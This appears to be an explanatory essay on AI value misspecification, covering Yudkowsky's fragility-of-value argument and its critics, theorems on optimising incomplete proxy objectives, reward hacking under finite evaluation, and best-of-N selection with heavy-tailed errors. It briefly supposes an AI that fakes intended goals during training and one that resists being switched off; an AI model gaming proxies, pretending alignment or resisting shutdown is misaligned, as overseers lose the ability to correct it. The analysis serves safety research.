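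Double counting still puts D last, because safety keeps some weight and D's terrible safety score lowers its total a lot. Safety also keeps some funding if the planners are dividing a fixed budget and each attribute's value rises with the logarithm of what they spend on it. Counting cost twice cuts safety's share of the money from 15% to 11%, while omitting safety would cut it to zero. The overall loss from double counting is equivalent to having 5.6% less to spend.

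Double counting can still do unlimited harm if the options allow the same bad trade over and over. Under the intended weights, giving up one point of safety is worthwhile only if it gains at least 0.43 points on cost. With cost counted twice, 0.21 points is enough. Each time a builder trades one point of safety for 0.3 points on cost, the score rises but the true value falls by 0.045. The builder would still refuse to give up a point of safety for only 0.1 points on cost, but would accept that trade, and any other that saved money, if the model omitted safety.

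## The argument that one missing value ruins the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that leaving out a single value could ruin the whole future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality.

In the essay's main example, a very powerful mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not the real things they are about, so it produces only the feelings. A third has no concern for conscious experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

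The argument depends on three premises, and critics have objected to all of them: that people value many separate things, that a strong optimiser changes whatever its objective leaves out, and that a future missing one value can be nearly worthless even if it is excellent in every other respect.

### How many values there are

Yudkowsky's case for the first premise comes from an earlier thought experiment. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a wheelchair user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The user has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a specified outcome more likely. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user sets it to maximise the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

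A better wish would specify that she should live, without burns or trauma, and stay in contact with her family. It would also have to specify whether saving her justifies the death of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. In a 2024 comment, he estimated the information required at between a hundred and a billion bits, perhaps a few tens of thousands, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

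Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replies that language models have made this much less of an obstacle. GPT-4 already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when they literally said something else. Developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. If so, the complexity of value shows only that AI systems should learn values from people instead of following a handwritten formula.

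Yudkowsky answers that he always expected advanced AI to know what people want. His thought experiment concerns how much information has to get into a system's preferences, and he grants that the essay doesn't rule out that getting it there is easy. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Neither disputes that there are many values, but they disagree about how much the success of language models implies for the rest of the problem.

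Others in that discussion point out that models trained to follow instructions both understand what people mean and act on it. This is good evidence about ordinary requests, but weaker evidence about a system that searches much harder for a high score than a chatbot does when answering a question.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known statement of the second premise in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

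A system has no reason to change an omitted variable that doesn't affect its objective, such as the colour of a clinic's walls. But if changing the variable raises the score even slightly, the system gains by changing it and loses nothing, so it continues until something else stops it. In the Outcome Pump example, a nuclear weapon would move the mother further than a gas explosion, and a still more powerful device could throw her out of the solar system. A formal proof covers cases where the omitted attributes compete with the included ones for scarce resources.

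One objection is that good things tend to go together. When firefighters carry someone out of a burning building, the person's distance from the fire and chance of survival both increase. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the usual reply, known as extremal Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The measure and the true objective may agree closely on familiar options, but a strong optimiser searches a far larger set, where they may disagree. The highest-scoring outcome would then be no better, by the true objective, than one picked at random.

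That conclusion requires the correlation to disappear completely. If it only weakens, the highest-scoring outcome may still be much better than a random one. Carlsmith accepts that the argument isn't conclusive and says its defenders need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation breaks down.

A system might also develop a missing value as a means to something else. For example, any successful mind may need boredom, since a mind that keeps repeating itself stops learning. Yudkowsky replies that a system needs to explore only enough to find something good, and then does best by repeating it.

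A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a system will have a million experiences, each new one has a random value between 0 and 1, and the system can repeat any experience it has had. If it decides in advance how many to try, it does best by trying about 1,400 and spending the remaining 99.9% of its time repeating the best one. With 100 million experiences, it should try only about 14,000, an even smaller share. In the online discussion of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky rated the probability of human-like boredom as "medium" for a naturally evolved alien species and "low" for an AI that maximises paperclips. These ratings are guesses, and another commenter complained that they had no supporting arguments.

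Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether AI systems will optimise this hard. A thermostat pursues a temperature, but it doesn't try to acquire resources for better heating. Grace thinks many useful AI systems could be closer to the thermostat. If extreme optimisation gives users results they hate, they have a reason to choose systems that do less of it. But as Grace acknowledges, some of the harm would fall on other people, so the market could still produce more extreme optimisation than is good for society.

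Limits on a system's actions could also help. Carlsmith argues in a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, that an AI system's motives don't need to closely resemble a person's if it reliably rejects dangerous actions. A building code protects the clinic in the same way, even if the builder cares only about money. But the code has to cover the dangerous shortcuts the builder finds.

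### Why the other values might not compensate

The third premise is incompatible with an additive model with bounded scores. In such a model with ten equally weighted attributes, a future that was perfect except for a complete lack of variety would still be worth 90% of the best possible one. Yudkowsky says it would be worth almost nothing, and that the same is true for more than one value when it alone is missing. Changing the weights cannot produce this result, because two attributes cannot each have almost all the weight.

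Yudkowsky's milder wording elsewhere also conflicts with an additive model. According to *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), losing any one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would remove most of the expected value of the future. If a future that scores worst on every attribute has a value of zero, each of the three would need a weight above 0.5, but the weights can't sum to more than 1.

Consciousness is the clearest case for a multiplicative model. If no one is conscious to enjoy a discovery, making it more brilliant may add nothing. One attribute could also ruin the total in an additive model with no lower limit on its scores, as it did for clinic design D. But a future ruined this way would be terrible, whereas Yudkowsky describes most of these futures as dull or pointless.

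If the missing value is boredom, the loss depends on how quickly repetition reduces value. Suppose each repetition is worth 90% of the one before. The total can't exceed ten times the value of the first experience, however many times the mind replays it. A million different experiences of the same quality would be worth a million times as much as one, so the repetitive future has at most 0.001% of the value of the varied one.

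Its value is still positive, however. The outcome counts as catastrophic degradation only if it is worse than leaving things as they were, which depends on what the repeated experience replaces. If the mind fills empty space with it, people have missed an enormous opportunity but are no worse off than before. The result is much worse than doing nothing if the mind takes apart inhabited planets for materials.

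In the online discussion, one commenter objected that many human values would probably survive in some futures without special effort. Another answered that this doesn't help if losing one critical value is enough to ruin the outcome, but left open whether any value is that critical. The economist Robin Hanson, who had read all the supporting essays, still rejected the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate because people judge it by the values it gave them. This explains the apparent luck, but it doesn't show that other values would produce a worthless future.

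### Omitting a value and getting it slightly wrong

Grace's main objection is that *Value is Fragile* considers only values that are missing altogether, so its examples show little about the effects of smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet AI systems that learn from photographs produce faces that almost always have noses. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Experiments by Bond and colleagues confirm that people leave out some of their own objectives when listing them, but a system that learns from many examples may make different mistakes.

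The difference can be very large, even if every attribute is essential. Suppose an AI system divides a fixed budget among the clinic's four attributes, and the clinic's value is the product of the four amounts, each raised to the power of its weight. The best plan gives each attribute a share of the budget equal to its weight, so safety should get 15%. The table shows what happens if the system learns too low a weight for safety but keeps the other weights in the same proportion to each other.

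| Learned weight for safety | Value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (correct) | 100% |
| 0.015 | 80% |
| 0.0015 | 57% |
| 0.00015 | 41% |
| 0 | 0% |

Giving safety a thousandth of its correct weight still preserves 41% of the value, while omitting safety loses all of it. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about missing values and Grace about learned ones. The result would be less reassuring if safety had a threshold. For example, if inspectors closed any clinic that spent less than 5% of its budget on safety, a weight of 0.015 would be as bad as zero.

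Defenders of the argument reply that a face generator has an easier task than a strong optimiser, because it imitates its training data instead of searching for whatever gets the highest score. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, without requiring the image to look natural, they often get patterns that look like noise. Similarly, a learned objective might score ordinary outcomes accurately but give its highest score to a terrible one. Grace's comparison is therefore most convincing for systems that stay close to what people have already done.

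Yudkowsky has also claimed, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall rapidly. This may be compatible with the table, because changing one character in a program can change the objective a lot, by deleting a whole term or turning a plus into a minus. Grace expects errors from training to have small effects, and thinks more data would reduce them further. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goals during training, since its real goals could be almost anything.

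### Values already differ between people

If small differences in values were ruinous, people would also be a danger to one another. Grace argues that human values cover a region instead of a single point, and that even one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. An AI system whose values fell inside that region would, on average, decide the future no worse than another person would.

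Carlsmith says some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one in which people had wonderful experiences without any contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, their values would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday choices, but with complete control of the universe, the first might fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

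Carlsmith argues that these differences haven't caused a disaster yet because nobody has had that much control. Laws, rival powers and other checks have kept any one person's values from ruling everything, so we haven't seen what would happen if they did. Peaceful disagreement is therefore good evidence about optimisation under constraints, but weak evidence about optimisation without them. Carlsmith still thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, even with complete control. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even under extreme optimisation.

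### Testing whether one value is essential

Researchers could test the third premise directly with methods from decision analysis. They could describe a future that is excellent in every respect, then ask people how much of its value would disappear if it lacked only variety, only contact with reality, or only consciousness. In an additive model, these losses are the attributes' weights, so the losses for all attributes must sum to 100%. If people gave 60%, 70% and 90% for these three alone, no additive model could fit their answers. Losses of 5% or 10% would count against Yudkowsky's claim that these values are essential.

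The answers might not be very reliable, because people adjust weights too little even when an ordinary price range changes, and these futures are far outside anyone's experience. As Carlsmith's friends show, the answers could also vary greatly between people, so a value might be essential for some and minor for others.

Experiments with learned objectives can test Grace's claim about the kind of error that training produces. Researchers can train a reward model on human judgments, optimise an AI system against it increasingly hard, and have people assess the results independently. If the results stay only slightly below their best level however hard the system optimises, the errors are probably small and spread out, as Grace expects. If the results collapse and people can trace the collapse to one neglected attribute, that would support Yudkowsky, especially if restoring the attribute to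 the objective prevented the collapse.

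## Theorems on optimising an incomplete objective when resources are scarce

An optimiser gains by reducing whatever its objective omits if this frees resources for what the objective includes. Economists proved a version of this for employees decades before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would neglect things the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

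In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can reward only the tasks it can measure. A bonus for one task draws attention away from the others, so the best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured tasks become more important. Proposition 1 covers an extreme case, a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Suppose the builder has ten hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on detail multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Five hours on each gives a value of 25. Any bonus for speed makes the builder spend all ten hours on speed, which gives a value of 0, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price.

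This solution relies on the builder's goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks. Designers can't rely on goodwill from software that only maximises a score, so they can't solve the problem by leaving the score out.

### Attributes that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) adapts this idea to AI. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses some of the resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

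The designers give an AI system a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system changes the world step by step to increase this proxy, always within the resource constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the system works.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its floor (Theorem 1). To prove this, suppose one omitted attribute were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum, and the state wasn't final.

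This result makes precise Stuart Russell's warning that optimisers push omitted variables to extremes, at least where lowering a variable frees resources the system can use.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof never uses the assumption that people value the attributes in the proxy, so it also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people want. Someone who cares about health but maximises step count will eventually cut into sleep to fit in more steps, and the correlation between steps and health will disappear.

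### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that ending at the floor isn't always bad. How bad it is depends on the floor and on how much people value the attribute. Their example is a content recommendation system that affects four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

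The paper plots how value first rises and then falls, and the end points are easy to calculate. With a floor of zero, the best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that adds up only some of the attributes divides the whole budget equally among those and leaves the rest at zero. The table compares the results with two possible starting points. The first has revenue and engagement quality at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, and the second has all four at 4.

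| Attributes omitted | Final total | Change from a start of 18 | Change from a start of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| One | 17.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Two | 14.1 | −3.9 | −1.9 |
| Three | 10.0 | −8.0 | −6.0 |

Optimising an incomplete objective can raise the total before lowering it. Suppose the total starts at 18 and the system optimises revenue and engagement quality by taking equally from diversity and well-being. The total rises at first because diversity and well-being start with more than their best share of the budget. It peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5, so anyone who checks the system before then sees only improvement. The total then declines, and falls below 18 once diversity and well-being are down to about 2.3.

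These losses are limited. Omitting one attribute loses 2.7, and the value-loss bound for fixed options would have allowed a loss of 5, since the omitted attribute falls from 5 to 0. No proxy of this kind can end with a total below 10, because a negative number also has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as an instance of their main theorem, but it can't show the unlimited losses that the theorem allows.

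### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives two conditions for unlimited loss. The first is that, for any chosen level of value, however low, the states that the resource constraint allows and that are worth at least that much form a compact set when the floors are ignored. Here, compactness means that continued change in any direction eventually either exhausts the resources or takes value below the chosen level. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy ends with value at or below the chosen level.

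The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that the set of states worth at least the chosen level contains one with the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute, as long as the floor allows it, and spend the freed resources on an included one to raise the proxy further. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its value is below the chosen level. Since the level was arbitrary, a lower floor can always make the result worse. Conversely, if compactness fails, a system can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without value staying below some level.

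Neth has a two-attribute example that satisfies the compactness condition. Value is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy is x alone:

| Floor for y | Final x | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the system gain another 0.07 of x by giving up ten units of y. Value here is a sum with equal weights, so using an additive value model does not protect against this loss when the floor is very low, just as it did not protect against clinic design D.

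Proposition 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives a more intuitive set of conditions that guarantee compactness. Value and resource use must both be sums over the attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed minimum of resources. Returns must also diminish, meaning that the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute increases and eventually approaches zero. Moving resources from well-being to revenue may be worthwhile at first. But each further unit moved adds less value through revenue and loses at least as much through well-being, so continuing the trade eventually does more harm than good.

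Without diminishing returns, the result depends on which attribute the proxy omits. In another of Neth's examples, value is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. Optimising a proxy that includes only y leads to the best possible state, and a lower floor for x improves the result further, because each unit of x given up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Optimising a proxy that includes only x gives a total value of 5 if the floor for y is 0, and −5 if the floor is −10.

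### The shape of value and the height of the floor

The recommendation example can show how the two conditions combine. The budget stays the same, and value is either the sum of the attributes or the sum of their natural logarithms. With logarithms, an extra unit of an attribute adds more value when that attribute is scarcer. The table shows the final value at different floors when the proxy omits one attribute.

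| Floor of the omitted attribute | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.97 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 18.23 | 5.24 |
| 0.1 | 17.42 | 2.96 |
| 0.001 | 17.32 | −1.65 |
| 0 | 17.32 | Minus infinity |
| *Best possible* | *20* | *6.44* |
| *Start (3, 3, 6, 6)* | *18* | *5.78* |

With a floor of 2, omitting the attribute leaves people slightly better off than at the start under either formula. As the floor falls to zero, the plain sum levels off a little below its starting value, while the sum of logarithms falls without limit. The omitted attribute is as important as the others in every row, so the difference can't be due to its weight.

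Under the definition used so far, even the plain sum degrades catastrophically when the system starts at 18, because it ends at 17.3. "Catastrophic" is too strong a word for a loss of 0.7. The value of the baseline partly determines whether an outcome is worse than it, but how much worse the outcome can get depends on the shape of the value function and the floor.

The loss is infinite because value is measured on a logarithmic scale. The product of the four attributes ranks all outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, but on the product scale the start is worth 324, the best state 625 and the final state 0. The final state is the worst possible, and much worse than the start, on both scales.

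### Does the theorem explain real failures?

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on the floor. In the example with x + y, a system that starts at (2, 2) and maximises x raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if the floor for y is zero. It lowers the total only if the floor is below about −0.26. So a designer who knows that compactness holds still doesn't know whether the proxy will make things worse.

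Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every value function with a lower bound. If no state can be worth less than −100, the set of feasible states worth at least −100 contains every feasible state and is unbounded. Yet rescaling value to fit a fixed range doesn't change which states are better than others, and the proxy still leads to the same bad state, so the rescaling shouldn't affect whether that state counts as a failure.

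Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the states, so the choice of scale makes no difference.

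In the recommendation example, the best state with one attribute at zero has a total of 17.3. Actual Balance therefore holds when the starting total is 18 but fails when it is 16. The proxy that omits two attributes still lowers the total from 16 to 14.1, so a proxy can do harm even when Actual Balance fails.

The condition assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since it takes as given that losing the attribute would be worse than the present. But people can judge it directly by asking whether any achievable world with no community well-being would be better than the present one. Checking the compactness condition requires judgments about states of unlimited badness, which are much harder to make.

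Neth also separates two kinds of loss. The ideal loss is how far the state the proxy produces falls below the best possible state, and the actual loss is how far it falls below the starting state. When the starting state has a value of 16, omitting one attribute leads to an ideal loss of 2.7 and an actual loss of −1.3, which is a gain. It would be worth giving up as much as 2.7 in value to measure the missing attribute, even though the incomplete proxy already improves on the starting state.

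All these results concern the final state. They give no indication of how long a system takes to get there.

### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies and a combination of them. Besides compactness, they assume that the functions are smooth, that value is concave (returns don't increase) and that cost is convex (each extra unit takes at least as many resources as the last).

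The first remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. If diversity and well-being can't change, any rise in a correctly weighted proxy raises true value by the same amount. The system would raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, which lifts the total from 18 to 19.5, and then stop. This is safe, but it misses the best state because diversity and well-being stay at 6 each. The main difficulty is that a system has to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed.

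Another approach is to update the proxy at regular intervals. If the system can waste resources, these updates guarantee nothing, because the system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. Switching the system off immediately then gives the best guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which takes from an omitted attribute only what it needs to improve the proxy.

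They also define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by spending one more unit of resources on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, then small efficient improvements in the proxy also improve true value. At the start of 18, the sensitivities of revenue and engagement quality are twice those of the other two, so the designers' proxy is the right one for now. The people in charge have to replace it or stop the system before the order of the sensitivities changes. They can do this only if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to respond and doesn't stop them from intervening.

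The combined remedy uses a proxy with only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, holds all the others constant, and then picks a new pair. It converges to the best possible state. In the recommendation example it takes four rounds:

| Round | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
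| 2 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy here contains at most two attributes, yet nothing is lost. The weakness, as Neth argues, is that choosing the pairs requires knowing the sensitivity of every attribute, including those that designers left out because they couldn't measure them. Designers who could measure every attribute would have little need for a proxy.

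Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy, watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping when they get worse. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it can fail if the harm appears late, if something else causes the decline, or if the system resists being switched off. Still, it seems more realistic than tracking sensitivities, because it requires only a general sense of whether things are improving.

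### If a little of the true objective remains

Theorem 2 assumes that the system places no value on the omitted attributes. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes this assumption in a model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, and its evaluators check only some of them. The agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluators' score, with share λ, and the designers' true objective, with share 1 − λ. The unchecked dimensions therefore keep a fraction 1 − λ of their true weight.

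Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the unchecked dimensions, and that the result is always worse than the best possible one. The recommendation example fits their model if the effort spent on each attribute equals the square of that attribute's value, which lets us calculate the loss. Suppose the evaluators give the correct weights to whatever they check.

| Share of the evaluators' score (λ) | Total with one attribute unchecked | Total with two unchecked |
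|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
| 0.9 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 14.1 |

Keeping half the true weight removes most of the loss. Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, which is right within their model, but it can still be small.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and pairs of tools add more because the agent has to use them together correctly. If half of all pairs interact, ten tools create about 33 dimensions and a hundred create about 2,575. Evaluators who check three dimensions per tool would cover over 90% of the dimensions with ten tools and 12% with a hundred.

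The falling coverage follows from their assumptions, but their conclusion that distortion must rise as coverage falls needs a further assumption. With λ at 0.9 and the same square-root relationship between effort and quality, an agent achieves 58% of the best possible value when evaluators check 10% of the dimensions, but 77% when they check 1%. If they checked nothing, the agent's weights would be in the correct proportions. Distortion does keep growing if evaluators concentrate the same total reward on fewer dimensions as coverage falls, which may well happen in practice.

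### Including every attribute may not be enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an objective that includes every attribute and increases with each, but trades them off wrongly. They assume that the set of possible states is bounded. Optimising such an objective always leads to the Pareto frontier, the states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. They also prove (Theorem 6.1) that any point on the frontier, however little people value it, is the unique best state for some objective of this kind.

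For example, a restaurant might train an AI manager to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both still lead the manager to sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the recommendation example, weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1 produce a total of 10.3, which is worse than omitting two attributes and weighting the other two correctly. So including every attribute in the objective doesn't guarantee a good result, although it prevents the worst outcomes in this example because every point on the frontier has a total of at least 10.

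Another theorem shows that a continuous objective can match human values almost everywhere and still give its highest score to the worst possible state, however small the permitted disagreement. Adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point produces such an objective. In a railway example, two switches can be set in four ways. The AI system's objective matches human values for three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

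These results are broader than Theorem 2, but Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful objectives exist, whereas Theorem 2 applies to every incomplete proxy that meets its conditions. They acknowledge that the spike isn't a natural function and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce one. The three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, in which a small bonus for progress keeps an agent from ever reaching its goal, is more worrying in this respect because a common training method can produce that error.

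### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider objectives that score only outcomes, without a list of attributes. They ask how much information about human preferences such an objective must contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimises it.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. One is the value of acting at random, as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of competently pursuing a random objective, which could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on outcomes being unboundedly bad, and this avoids Neth's objection to compactness.

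Theorem 1 of this paper gives a minimum number of bits for a safe objective, as the product of two factors. The first depends on how rare good outcomes are, and the second is 1 divided by the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor matters because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly.

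Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing a random objective is worth about 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If the most achievable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, a safe objective needs at least 4 million bits. If the chance is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least as many comparisons as bits. Making good outcomes a thousand times rarer would only raise the first factor from 4 bits to 9. Marklund and colleagues consider far rarer good outcomes, and suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes.

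The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. This is a very strong assumption. People who dislike one kind of power cut will dislike most others, and a reward model is useful because it generalises from the examples it has seen. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because if one outcome in a group is impossible, the similar ones probably are too. That may be true of some groups, but it is less convincing for broader ones. The theorems show that safety is impossible without generalisation, but they do not establish how much generalisation real systems need.

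Marklund and colleagues' last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. It concerns an agent that has to stay close to a harmless baseline policy, with a parameter that controls how hard it may optimise. For any amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing no more than that amount and a parameter setting that together let the agent do better than the baseline on average. The only condition is that, among baseline policies that look equally good, some sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the setting, and a setting that is safe for one objective could be too high for another.

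## Choosing from very many options: thin and heavy tails

The theorems in the last section concern systems that move resources around until an objective stops rising. Many systems optimise more simply, by generating many options and keeping the one that scores highest. In best-of-N selection, for example, a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks one. If the score omits an attribute, the true value of the pick can keep rising with N, level off or collapse. Which of these happens depends mostly on how often extreme scores occur and what produces them.

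### Normally distributed scores

In the earlier model with equally weighted attributes, if all scores are normally distributed, the pick's expected full score is r times the expected maximum of N draws, where r is the correlation between the full and reduced totals. That maximum is 1.54 standard deviations for ten options and 4.86 for a million, and it grows without limit as N increases. As long as r is positive, adding options therefore always raises the pick's expected full score.

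The table uses five attributes with a correlation of −0.2 between each pair, so r is 0.63. The second and last columns are in standard deviations of the full score, and the third is in standard deviations of the missing attribute.

| Options | Full score of the pick | Missing attribute of the pick | Picks more than 3 below average on it | Full score if those picks lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
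| 10 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | −2.1 | 12% | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 | −3.1 | 54% | −2.3 |

The missing attribute gets steadily worse as the number of options grows, but if value is a plain sum, the full score already includes that decline. In the best of a million options, each of the four included attributes is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and their combined gain is twice the missing attribute's loss.

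The decline matters if value drops sharply at low levels of the missing attribute. The last column assumes that any option more than 3 standard deviations below average on that attribute is a disaster, such as a clinic that has to close. Few options are this bad, but over half of the picks from a million options are. Under this assumption, the pick's actual value peaks at around a hundred options, and with a million it is far worse than that of a random choice.

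Even in the plain sum, the winner's reduced score overstates its value. The option with the highest reduced score out of a million is 4.86 standard deviations above average on that score but only 3.07 on the full one. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this kind of shortfall to the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to overestimating its value, even if every estimate is unbiased.

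If r is negative, each option after the first lowers the expected value, so a small test would reveal the problem. With normal scores and a plain sum, the expected value never rises and then falls as options are added.

### The missing attribute as an error in the score

Research on heavy tails usually treats the proxy score as the true score plus an error. When a model omits an attribute, the error is that attribute's contribution with its sign reversed, so a house with terrible foundations scores too high by the amount the foundations should have lowered its score. If the error has a heavy upper tail, a few options have enormous defects in the omitted attribute.

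Choosing the option with the highest score makes such defects more likely when the defects themselves raise the score, as when a builder saves money on foundations. If a clinic's safety is unrelated to its cost, access and quality, choosing on those three leaves expected safety at the average for all clinics, however unsafe the worst ones are.

Most of the theorems assume that the error is independent of the true score. For an omission, this means that, on average, the builder's savings exactly offset the damage to the foundations, so bigger defects raise the proxy score without changing the true value.

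### What an extreme score reveals

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. Financial returns are a standard example. To see why this matters, suppose half of all options have a true value of 1 and the other half 0, and each score includes an independent error. The table shows the probability that an option with a given score has a true value of 1.

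| Score | Normal error | Laplace error (exponential tails) | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If a good option is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0, a score of 10 requires an error of 9 from a good option or 10 from a bad one. With normally distributed errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that the option is almost certainly good. With heavy-tailed errors, the two are nearly equally likely, so we learn little from the score about whether the option is good, and we would learn almost nothing from a score of 100.

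Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally when true value is bounded. As N grows, the pick's expected value approaches the maximum with normal errors, a plateau with Laplace errors, and the expected value of a random option with heavy-tailed errors.

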